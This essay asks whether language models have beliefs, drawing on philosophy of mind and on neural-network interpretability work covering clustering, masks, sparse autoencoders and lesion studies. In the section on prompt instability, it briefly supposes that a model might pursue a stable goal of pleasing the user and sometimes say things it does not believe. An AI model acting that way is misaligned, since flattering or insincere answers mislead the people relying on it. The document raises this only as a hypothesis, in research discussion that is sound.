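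A third example shows that the two features can be hard to apply. Eckhard Hess showed men two photographs of the same girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found the retouched picture more attractive but generally couldn't identify any difference. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, so the information looks accessible. Stich replied that such a question would cause the men to form a new belief, whereas a question about your mother's maiden name brings up a belief you already had. He thought we resist calling the original state a belief because it was isolated from the men's other beliefs.

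Philosophers disagree about whether conscious access or inferential integration matters more for belief. A post on the Brains blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives the example of someone who can consciously judge that a certain principle of syntax is true. This person also believes that if the principle is true, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken, yet has no tendency to conclude that he is. The person has conscious access to the state, but the state is not inferentially integrated with their other beliefs, so anyone who counts it as a belief must think that access is enough. Inference is easier to test in a language model, because we do not know whether these systems are conscious, and a model may repeat a grammar textbook's account of a rule without reporting the state it uses to apply the rule.

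An encapsulated system cannot use relevant information held elsewhere, whereas a subdoxastic state holds information that other systems cannot access. Part of a network could have either restriction without the other.

Language models contain plausible candidates for subdoxastic states. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", a model has to track whether the subject is plural. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites an experiment in which erasing information about number from a model's activity impaired its choice of verb. The model therefore held and used that information, but we wouldn't normally conclude that it believed the subject was plural. To find out more, we could tell the model that Anna wins a prize if the subject of the next sentence is plural, and then ask whether she has won. If erasing the state impairs the choice of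 verb but not the answer about Anna, the state is cut off from ordinary inference. So a probe together with one successful intervention may have found only a subdoxastic state.

### Modules all the way up

Fodor proposed a modest form of modularity, which limits modules to systems for input and output. *Moderately Massive Modularity* therefore places it at one extreme of a spectrum. According to the massive modularity hypothesis, the systems that form beliefs, solve problems and make plans are modular too. Carruthers has given the most thorough defence of this hypothesis.

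Peter Carruthers agrees with Fodor that central systems can't be modules in Fodor's sense. He drops several features from the definition, including speed, shallow outputs and encapsulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires only that damage can disable a module separately and that other systems cannot monitor its internal workings.

Carruthers does keep a weaker form of encapsulation, called wide-scope encapsulation. A system has it if it can draw on some outside information while it works, but not all of it. For example, a mechanism for detecting cheats might be able to use your memories of a particular person but nothing you know about botany. Fodor meant narrow-scope encapsulation, in which a system can draw on no outside information while it works. He would call the cheat-detection mechanism unencapsulated, so his argument does not rule it out.

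Carruthers expects such systems mainly because the mind works by computation and must finish its computations with the time and resources it has. He claims that only a system closed to at least some outside information can do this, and concludes that the mind consists entirely of systems of this kind. The philosopher Richard Samuels objects that a system with access to all information can still finish on time, as long as it doesn't use all of it. And even if every system in the mind were closed to some information, it would not follow that each was a separate module.

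The argument is even weaker for transformers. For text of a given length, a standard transformer performs a fixed number of operations to produce each token, and it uses every weight whatever the text is about. It therefore does not need sealed stores to finish its computation, though they might help in other ways, for instance by stopping unrelated facts from interfering with one another.

Carruthers also argues that complex organisms can evolve only if natural selection can modify their parts separately. Critics respond that some traits can't change separately. For instance, the number of lungs depends on the same developmental mechanisms as the body's symmetry. Carruthers's argument doesn't carry over directly to networks either, because training usually adjusts all of a network's weights together.

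Even if these general arguments fail, experiments might still show that central cognition is modular, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little evidence of this so far. For example, people who have trouble reasoning about social exchange also have other social impairments, which counts against the proposal that this reasoning has its own dedicated mechanism. People who do well on one demanding mental task also tend to do well on others, as we would expect if a general mechanism underlies them all. A defender of massive modularity can reply that modules might share components. This reply is relevant to neural networks, where many functions use the same neurons.

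A modular mind also needs some way to get information to the right module. Fodor argued that something has to sort the outputs of perception and send each one to the appropriate module, and that this sorter would itself have to handle every subject. The psychologist Clark Barrett replied that no sorter is necessary. Input systems could place their outputs in a common pool, and each module could respond to whatever fits it, as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape. A transformer's residual stream looks a little like this pool. But if every module can read everything in the pool, the modules need not be sealed off from one another.

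### Beliefs in several stores

A mind could also keep its beliefs in separate stores without having separate mechanisms for reasoning about them, which is called fragmentation. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated it with his own beliefs about Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Lewis explained that different parts of his system of beliefs guided him in different situations, so he never used all three at once. He corrected the conflict once he noticed it.

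This explains how a sensible person can hold inconsistent beliefs without drawing absurd conclusions. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If Lewis had reasoned from all his beliefs at once, he could have validly inferred that the moon is made of cheese. If he instead reasoned from one store at a time, and each store was consistent, he never had a contradiction to reason from.

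Fragmentation also makes it cheaper to keep beliefs consistent. Imagine a person with 1,000 beliefs who wants to find every inconsistent trio like Lewis's. There are

1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000

trios to check. If the beliefs are in ten stores of 100 and only one store is in use, the number falls to

100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700.

That is about a thousandth of the work, but the person will miss any conflict between beliefs in different stores.

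Andy Egan (not the Egan who defended folk psychology against Ramsey and colleagues) later argued that fragmentation can be an advantage for creatures whose belief-forming mechanisms are fast and fallible. If we automatically believe much of what we see or hear, it may be better for a false belief to affect one part of the mind than all of it. Eric Mandelbaum and Joseph Bendaña used evidence from cognitive science to develop fragmentation into a theory of how human memory stores beliefs.

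Stephens reaches a similar conclusion from modularity. He describes a system in which encapsulated mechanisms and rules of thumb revise beliefs. It would approximate the revisions that rationality requires with manageable effort, but some of its beliefs would be practically impossible to revise and some of its inconsistencies could not be fixed. He thinks certain delusions are examples, such as Capgras delusion, in which a patient insists that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. On his account, such a delusion can result from a modular system working as designed.

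Anyone who accepts fragmentation has to give up the idea that a person either believes something or doesn't. Lewis believed that the railway ran north to south when he relied on one store of beliefs, but when he relied on another, his other beliefs implied that it didn't. We would also have to expect less of people, since they may know two facts for years without putting them together.

A serious objection is that fragmentation can explain too much, because we could account for any contradiction by saying that the person has one more store of beliefs. Defenders need independent evidence of where the boundaries between stores are. If a store is real, the same circumstances should activate it each time, its beliefs should tend to come to mind together, and a correction made in one store should sometimes fail to reach another. A person who gives contradictory answers at random would not show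 this pattern.

Language models also sometimes seem unable to use what they have learned. In 2024, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" may be unable to answer questions that begin with B. This looks a little like a fact that only certain cues can reach. But the model may simply have learned to produce B after A, in which case there is no sealed-off store of facts. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test whether several facts become available and unavailable together.

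### Beliefs without a particular layout

All the views so far, including the demand for discreteness, make belief depend on how information is organised inside the mind. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett think it depends instead on whether we can make sense of a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett writes that a system whose behaviour can be predicted well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *AI Wellbeing*).

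Dispositionalists hold that to have a belief is to have certain dispositions. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. He defines desire in a corresponding way, so we have to work out someone's beliefs and desires together. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may think it will stay dry, or he may enjoy getting wet.

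Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief involves dispositions to reason and feel as well as to behave. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge is disposed to go there when they want milk, to conclude that they needn't buy any, and to feel surprised if they find none. The last is a disposition to have a conscious experience. He treats someone with only some of the dispositions typical of a belief as a borderline case. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note, an AI system that is not conscious could still be a borderline believer if it behaved and reasoned in the right ways.

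On views like these, whether a network has beliefs depends on how it behaves, not on how it stores information. Network A would not have beliefs because it can do so little. A much larger network that stored information in the same way could count as having beliefs if it acted appropriately across a wide enough range of circumstances.

The belief might be outside the network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss simulated characters that Park and colleagues built by connecting a language model to a file of written memories. One character, which had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents of its simulated town and included their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for such a character's belief that P is a sentence in its memory file stating that P. The sentence easily meets part of the demand for discreteness, since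 anyone can delete it and leave the others in place.

A standard objection to interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs to things that obviously have none. For example, we could say that a thermometer believes it is 20 degrees and wants to tell us so. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report the usual reply, that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer fails this test because the expansion of its liquid explains everything it does.

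Ned Block's "Blockhead" is a harder case. This imaginary machine holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a list of every possible exchange. It could be as convincing as a person, but few people would say that it believes what it says. A dispositionalist can exclude it by requiring a system to draw inferences as well as produce the right words, but whether a system draws inferences depends partly on what happens inside it. The example does not apply directly to language models. As Millière and Buckner point out, these models produce text that never appeared in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

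These views also have some difficulty with Inspector Clouseau. He has the dispositions that go with both his belief about the train and his belief about the hotel, whichever one he uses. If there is a fact about which belief he used, we may have to look inside his head to find it. A dispositionalist can accept this and treat the inside of the system as evidence about how a particular inference happened, without requiring every believer to be built the same way.

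### Judging a language model on representation and action

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They say that on nearly every theory, beliefs and desires involve some combination of the two. A model could represent the world in detail but behave too erratically to have beliefs, or it could behave well for the wrong reasons.

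For internal representations, Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from different theories:

- The state carries information about the world.
- It affects what the system does.
- It takes part in something like ordinary reasoning.
- Its structure resembles the structure of what it represents.
- It results from a process of selection, as an animal's perceptual states result from evolution.

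Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Probes trained on its activity could still classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers altered the activity that represented a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The model also did just as well on games that began with one of the four possible opening moves when the researchers had left those games out of its training data.

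Other experiments involve language models proper. GPT-3, which had seen only text, was given a few examples of reds described in numbers and could then work out how to describe blues. This suggests it had learned how colours relate to one another. Researchers could also use probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama-2. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world.

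That conclusion is well supported for the first two conditions, at least in the cases researchers have studied closely, but the evidence about reasoning is weaker. Later work suggests that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules, some of which conflict. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence it uses its representation of the board to try out future moves. That representation may guide its next move without being the kind of model a player uses to plan.

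The selection condition shows more about representation than about belief. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training favours whatever reduces a model's errors, and that representing the world helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could agree and still deny that the representations of a model trained only on text have truth as part of their purpose, as beliefs do.

Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have dispositions to act. They reject the idea that producing text is too limited to count as acting, since a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. They also cite models that played economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. GPT-3 tended to offer more if it had already played the game as the person receiving the offer. It may have been taking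 the other player's position into account, but the earlier game could also have influenced its offers in some simpler way.

Coding agents, which are language models with access to tools, provide stronger evidence. They can divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a certain file contains the bug and wants the tests to pass.

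Goldstein and Levinstein still have reservations, because users set the agents' goals, the agents begin each session without memories of earlier ones, and their behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions rather than a unified set of goals. The concern about memory applies less to systems like Park and colleagues' characters, which keep a written record of what happens to them. The concern about users is only a weak reason to deny that the agents have beliefs, since an employee who takes all their goals from a manager still has views about how to achieve them.

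Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly alter a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs and goals to the model. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. Alternatively, the model might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe.

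Evidence from inside the model can help decide between these replies. If the model gives conflicting answers in two conversations while the same internal state continues to guide its other inferences, it probably has a stable belief that it does not always express. If the internal state changes too, the idea of separate agents is more plausible. Another explanation is fragmentation, in which the two prompts drew on different stores in one model. If so, the same kinds of prompt should consistently produce the same conflicting answers, and researchers should be able to alter one store without changing the other.

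### What the views predict about a network

These are views about what beliefs are, so no experiment on a network can directly prove any of them right or wrong. Experiments can show whether a network has the kind of belief-like states each view describes. The predictions in the table are inferences from the views, since most of the views were developed to describe people.

| View | Where in a network to look | What would support it | What would count against it |
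|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs must be discrete | A subspace, a combination of weights or a pattern of activity for each belief | Researchers can change one belief and leave unrelated ones alone, and can show that the model used one belief and not another to reach a conclusion | At every level of description, changing one belief disturbs many unrelated ones |
| Beliefs lie outside modules | Whatever can draw on all the information the network holds, rather than its sealed parts | Relevant information from any subject can change what the model treats as true, while states inside sealed parts do not affect unrelated inferences | Encapsulated parts settle what the model treats as true, even when the network holds information that should change the answer |
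| Beliefs are in several partly sealed stores | Groups of states that become active together in particular contexts | The same contexts repeatedly produce the same conflicting answers, and a correction in one store fails to reach another | Contradictions occur at random, or a correction in one context reliably reaches all the others |
| Belief needs no particular layout | The behaviour of the whole system, including any external memory | The system acts and reasons consistently across many tasks and wordings, and attributing beliefs to it predicts what it will do better than simpler explanations can | Trivial changes of wording alter its behaviour so much that no set of beliefs and desires predicts it well |

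## Sorting a trained network's neurons into groups

To test these predictions, researchers must first decide which of a network's neurons or weights belong together. They can group neurons that are strongly connected, search for the weights that a particular task needs, or group neurons that respond to the same inputs. All of these methods will produce groups from almost any network, so it matters what researchers compare the groups with.

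### Clustering the connections

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) grouped neurons using only the network's weights. They treated each network as a graph in which neurons are points and connections are lines, each with a strength equal to the absolute value of its weight. A large negative weight therefore counts as much as a large positive one. They looked for groups of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network.

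To score a division into groups A and B, we add up the strengths of the lines that run between them, which gives cut(A,B). We also add up, for each neuron in A, the strengths of all the lines that touch it. This total is the volume of the group, vol(A), and a line inside the group counts towards it twice. The normalised cut is

cut(A,B)/vol(A) + cut(A,B)/vol(B),

and a low score means a clean division.

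Suppose a network has units 1 and 3 in one layer and units 2 and 4 in the next. The weight between 1 and 2 is 5, the weight between 3 and 4 is also 5, and the weight between 1 and 4 is 1. If we put 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, only the weak line crosses the boundary. Each group has a volume of 11, so the score is

1/11 + 1/11 ≈ 0.18.

If we instead put 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, both strong lines cross and the volumes are 12 and 10:

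10/12 + 10/10 ≈ 1.83.

The low score identifies the two nearly separate channels. Dividing by volume also makes the method less likely to cut off a single neuron. Splitting unit 2 from the rest would score 1.29, because every line touching unit 2 would cross the boundary.

With more than two groups, the score has one term for each group. Filan and colleagues normally used twelve groups, so their scores could range from 0 to 12. A large network has too many possible divisions to check them all, so they used an approximate method called spectral clustering. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the connections to position each neuron so that strongly connected neurons tend to be close together. A standard algorithm then groups nearby neurons.

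Any network with a mixture of strong and weak weights will have some fairly clean divisions, so Filan and colleagues compared each network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. Small, fully connected networks trained to recognise handwritten digits had lower (better) scores than all 50 of their shuffled copies, provided that training did not penalise large weights. Small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, never beat all 50 copies when trained on the same digits without that penalty. Several large image classifiers did better than at least 99 of 100 copies. A medium-sized classifier did so reliably only if the researchers had switched off random neurons during training and later removed its weakest weights. When the researchers divided the neurons into two groups instead of twelve, the fully connected networks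 did no better than their shuffled copies.

Even the successful divisions left much of the connection strength running between groups. Dividing the score by the number of groups gives roughly the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group. For one set of fully connected digit networks, this was 70 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled copies. For ResNet-50, one of the large classifiers, the figures were 34.4 and 34.9 per cent. A network can therefore score better than nearly all its shuffled copies by a very small margin.

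Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form because different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one task, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could usefully process each half separately. The networks trained to add scored further below their shuffled copies (8.46 against 9.18) than the networks trained to name the digit (8.92 against 9.04), which fits their hypothesis.

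Other experiments fit the hypothesis less well. Filan and colleagues expected networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines to be more clusterable than networks trained on either alone, but the mixture networks scored in between. They also trained networks to memorise arbitrary labels for images of random noise. The networks that succeeded when no neurons were switched off during training were about as clusterable as comparable digit networks, even though memorising noise has no obvious subtasks. Clusters in the weights are therefore weak evidence of separate functions.

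The method also depends on how we write down a network's weights. If a neuron only sets negative totals to zero, we can double its incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. But this changes the strengths of the lines between neurons, which might change the best division. The problem is worse in a transformer's residual stream, where we can rotate the coordinates freely. Filan and colleagues tested only image classifiers and similar small networks.

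### Whether the clusters have functions

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters like these have particular functions. They split each cluster by layer, removed the resulting groups one at a time, and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. For each group, they also removed 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer for comparison.

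An unusually large number of the clusters were important, but many were not, and the typical cluster was not always more important than a random group of neurons. In one medium-sized image classifier, the clusters were less important on average than random groups.

Hod and colleagues also generated an image to excite each cluster as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite a whole group of neurons, those neurons probably detect related features. The clusters generally did better than random groups on this test. However, removing a cluster did not tend to reduce accuracy on particular classes, such as dogs or ships, more selectively than removing random neurons did. The clusters may have handled features that many classes share. The tests cannot identify what a group does, so Hod and colleagues offered them as a way to find groups worth studying.

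### Searching for the weights a task needs

Researchers can also start with a task and look for the part of the network that performs it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this with individual weights. They thought grouping neurons could be misleading because one neuron may carry the results of several computations done by different weights.

Their method works as follows:

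1. Train a network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight w_i a switch b_i, which is either 0 or 1, so that the network uses w_i × b_i. Each switch starts with a 90 per cent chance of being on.
3. Run the network on one subtask, such as addition, and adjust these chances to reduce its errors. A penalty for keeping weights pushes the switches off unless the subtask needs them.
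4. Keep the weights whose switches have more than a 50 per cent chance of being on.

The switches that remain on form a mask for the subtask. Running the network with only the weights they select shows whether those weights are enough for the subtask. Deleting only those weights shows whether the network needs them.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether networks specialise, using different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse parts, using the same weights wherever they need the same function. They trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers, depending on an instruction. The masks for the two operations overlapped less in the middle of the network than near the input and output, so there was some specialisation.

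The researchers tested reuse by training networks to work out two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The networks learned addition twice instead of using the same weights for both sums. In an LSTM, one type of network, the weights in the mask for the first sum, on their own, gave 100 per cent accuracy on that sum and 1 per cent on the other. When the researchers deleted those weights, accuracy was 2 per cent on the first sum and 100 per cent on the second. Deleting the weights for the second sum had the opposite effect.

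This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same function, so a double dissociation can show that two parts are separate without showing that they do different kinds of work. In these experiments, whether tasks shared weights depended more on whether they shared inputs and outputs than on how similar they were. If a language model stored facts this way, it might hold several copies of one fact for different kinds of question, and correcting one copy might leave the others unchanged. The addition experiments cannot show whether language models do this, but they show that training does not always merge duplicates.

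Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network has to bring data to a shared part from different places, in the same format each time. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also tend to transform it. Attention heads, which mainly move information, might make this easier, but a transformer also did poorly when the researchers tested it on translating commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". After training the network on all the commands, they made a mask using examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, though other verbs appeared in combinations. If the network had applied one rule for "twice" to every verb, the mask should have kept everything it needed for "jump twice". But accuracy fell on the combinations missing from the mask's training examples, which suggests that the network used some weights only for particular combinations.

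Csordás and colleagues also found weights in image classifiers that mattered mainly for one class. When they made a mask without using any pictures of aeroplanes, the network tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds or ships, which often have blue backgrounds too. This is compatible with Hod and colleagues' finding that clusters of neurons did not belong to particular classes, because a neuron can serve many classes even if some of its weights matter for only one. Csordás and colleagues also searched specifically for weights that one class needed, whereas Hod and colleagues tested whatever groups the clustering produced.

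Searching for a mask is itself a kind of training, so with enough switches to set, the search might put together a subnetwork that performs the task in a way the full network never does. Deleting the chosen weights from the full network is a useful check, because a large drop in accuracy shows that the full network relied on at least some of them. But if two sets of weights can each do the task, the penalty favors a mask that keeps only one, and deleting that set may lower accuracy only slightly.

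### Grouping neurons and inputs together

A mask requires researchers to choose a task in advance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to find the functions and their neurons together. They ran many text samples through a language model and recorded A_ij, the average size of neuron i's activation over the tokens of sample j. They standardised each neuron's activity so that naturally active neurons would not dominate.

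They then divided the neurons into K groups, U_1 to U_K, and the samples into K matching groups, S_1 to S_K. The neurons in each group should be especially active on the samples in the matching group. The activation score measures this as the average activity across all the matched pairs of neurons and samples:

ξ = Σ_k Σ_{i in U_k, j in S_k} A_ij / Σ_k |U_k||S_k|,

where |U_k| and |S_k| are the numbers of neurons and samples in group k.

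Used alone, this score can favour one huge group and several tiny ones. Yu and colleagues therefore multiplied it by a balance score,

B = K / Σ_k 1/(|U_k||S_k|),

which is low if any group is very small. With 100 neurons and 100 samples, two groups of 50 neurons and 50 samples each would give a balance score of 2,500. If one group had 90 of each and the other had 10 of each, the score would be only about 198.

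The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It keeps the samples' groups fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the group that makes ξ × B largest. Then it keeps the neurons' groups fixed and does the same for the samples. It repeats both steps until a full round makes no changes. Because it always takes the best immediate move, it may stop at a division that no single move can improve but that is not the best overall.

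Yu and colleagues applied the method to three Qwen2.5 language models. When it sorted the neurons of the largest, which has about 7 billion parameters, into ten groups, it reached a combined score of 25.2 million. The best of five standard clustering methods reached 16.9 million. This is not very surprising, because only their algorithm maximises that score. As a more independent test, they trained a simple classifier to predict what kind of task a sample contained from the average activity of each group. It was right 77.5 per cent of the time with their groups and 75.9 per cent with those of the best competing method. Groups based on activity evidently carry information about the task, but the new method improves the predictions only slightly.

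They labelled the groups by having language models summarise the samples that activated each one most. Groups for programming, mathematics and writing appeared whether they asked for 10, 15 or 20 groups. With 20, more specific groups replaced the single one for algorithmic programming, including one for analysing and debugging code.

However, these groups are separate because the method assigns every neuron and every sample to exactly one group. If a neuron has an average activity of 1.0 on coding samples and 0.9 on mathematics samples, and is assigned to the coding group, the grouping doesn't show its activity on mathematics. Yu and colleagues adopted this rule to identify each neuron's main function, and they acknowledge that further analysis could find others. But earlier work found considerable overlap between the neurons active for different functions, and a method that rules out overlap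 cannot refute that finding. A neuron may also be active during a task without contributing to the answer. Determining whether it contributes requires an intervention, such as the lesion experiments on language models.

### Groups that can share neurons

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) handle overlap differently in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They group features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions, or features, chosen from a large set. For Gemma2-2B, the model they studied most closely, the set had 16,384 directions per layer. Groups of these directions can share neurons, much as rotated subspaces can.

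Sun and colleagues grouped features that responded to similar texts into 270 clusters, which they call parcels. Texts that strongly activated the same parcel were more alike in meaning than texts that activated different ones (average similarity 0.64 versus 0.43). They also linked parcels to 45 capabilities, such as language understanding. When they suppressed the parcels most closely linked to a capability, the model gave correct answers a lower probability than when they suppressed unrelated parcels. This result is better evidence of what the parcels do than the fact that their features are active together.

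Their procedure also helps produce neat groups. Before clustering the features of Gemma2-2B, they discarded the less selective half of those that had passed earlier checks. They also chose 270 parcels partly because a language model rated the resulting descriptions as accurate and distinct. We therefore cannot use the map to measure how much of the model's activity is unselective.

Sun and colleagues describe capabilities as distributed rather than localised. A parcel can include features from several layers, and a capability draws on many parcels to different degrees. They do not claim to have found a separate module for each capability. Like Yu and colleagues, they found recognisable functional structure in a language model's activity, but neither group showed that each neuron has only one function.

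### When groups appear during training

A finished network does not show when its specialised parts developed. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tracked this development in small networks that learned five arithmetic tasks at once: computing a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from inputs a and b. Training penalised the total absolute size of the weights, which tends to push many of them to zero or nearly zero.

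At five points in training, Shi and colleagues estimated how much each weight affected each task. They summarised the results with a modularity score, which is higher when each important weight mainly affects a single task. With a fairly strong penalty, the median score for the weights feeding the last hidden layer rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes through the training data to 0.88 after 5,000. With a stronger penalty, it reached 0.73 after 1,000 passes. Without the penalty, it was 0.28 at the end of training. The weights feeding the first hidden layer stayed comparatively unspecialised throughout.

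The design of the tasks may partly explain this pattern. All five used the same inputs, but each had its own output units, so the last layer was close to where the tasks had to separate anyway. Csordás and colleagues had likewise found that shared inputs and outputs encouraged shared weights. A language model answers every kind of question through the same output layer, so its last layers may not be the most specialised.

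A penalty on squared weights, which resembles the weight decay often used to train large models, left more diffuse and less specialised sets of weights. The penalty on absolute size produced specialisation here, but it made Filan and colleagues' digit networks less clusterable than their shuffled copies. The two studies used different networks, but the results suggest that each task can come to depend on a few weights without those weights forming a tightly connected cluster.

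Shi and colleagues also reused some of the parts. They took the weights for addition and multiplication from a trained network and ran them in sequence, using the result of a + b as an input to the multiplication. This reproduced a(a + b) without further training, and with the stronger penalties it was at least as accurate as the original network. But the researchers chose the order of the steps and converted each intermediate result into a suitable input. Csordás and colleagues thought this routing was hard for networks to learn, so the experiment shows that the parts can be reused without showing that the network itself reuses them.

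### Models with groups built in

In a mixture-of-experts model, designers replace a large MLP layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Researchers disagree about how far experts specialise by subject, with one handling law, for example, and another biology. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) argues that a "standing committee" of experts works across domains, and cites earlier findings that routing only weakly follows recognisable topics. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts perform narrower tasks, such as handling legal citations, although some in the middle and later layers come close to being subject experts. Experts can also specialise by language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 56.2 per cent of the experts in a Qwen model showed a preference for Hebrew or English, compared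 with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. Some of the disagreement about topics may come from treating each expert as a single unit. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that experts contain a mixture of neurons, but that neurons selected for only one domain are concentrated in certain experts. An expert can therefore contribute more to one subject than to others and still do several jobs, so even the divisions that designers build into a model need not match the divisions between its functions.

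## Whether damage to one group of neurons spares other abilities

In 2025 and 2026, several teams disrupted groups of neurons in language models to see which abilities would suffer, with conflicting results. One team found largely separate neurons for language and for different kinds of reasoning. Another found separate neurons for Chinese and for computer code, but none for biology or history.

### Finding the neurons that a task depends on

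The best evidence for modularity comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, in which Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda studied six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains, each of which corresponds to a network that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain:

- Language (8 tasks), such as making a verb agree with its subject.
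- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as judging whether an object will float.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

Nobody has tried many of these tasks on people in a brain scanner, so some of the assignments to domains are educated guesses.

For each task, the researchers prepared pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different right answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". They kept only the pairs for which the model got both answers right. They then used a method called attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the difference:

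1. Run the model on both prompts and record the neuron's activation at the last token before the answer.
2. Subtract its activation on the altered prompt from its activation on the original.
3. Calculate the gradient, which is how much a small increase in the neuron's activation would raise the model's score for "are" relative to its score for "is".
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3, and add up the products for all the pairs in the task.

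For one pair, neuron i's contribution is

a_i = (z_i − z_i′) × ∂L/∂z_i,

where z_i and z_i′ are its activations on the original and altered prompts, and L is the score for "are" minus the score for "is".

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and a gradient of 0.5. Its contribution is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1, so giving it its "key" activation should reduce the lead of "are" by about 1. A neuron with the same activations but a gradient of zero responds to the plural without affecting the verb, so its contribution is zero. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts also has a contribution of zero, even if the model could not do the task without it.

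Attribution patching is fast because a single backward pass gives the gradients for every neuron. But it assumes that a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, which is only roughly true, so researchers need to check the results by intervening on the model.

### How much the tasks share

Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They compared the sets for different tasks using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The index averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

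These percentages are easy to misread. If two tasks have 1,000 neurons each and share 229, the index is

229 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 229) ≈ 12.9%.

If two tasks share 58 of their top neurons, the overlap is 3.0 per cent. Two random sets of the same size, drawn from a million neurons, would share about one. Tasks in different domains therefore share many more top neurons than chance would produce. Two tasks in the same domain typically differ in more than three-quarters of their top neurons, so the tasks in a domain do not all use one fixed set.

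A clustering algorithm that grouped tasks by their shared neurons nearly reproduced the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and later layers, although many language neurons are also in early layers.

### What the interventions damaged

Han and colleagues selected the top neurons for one task and disrupted them while the model performed another. They replaced the neurons' activations with those from an altered version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

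| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Average drop on other tasks in that domain | Average drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language and reasoning show a double dissociation. Disrupting language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and disrupting reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. This is good evidence of specialisation, though the language neurons might still use information from the rest of the network.

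The difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning. The overall average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 same-domain pairings. Weighting the four domains equally reduces the average drop from 25.9 to 19.1 points.

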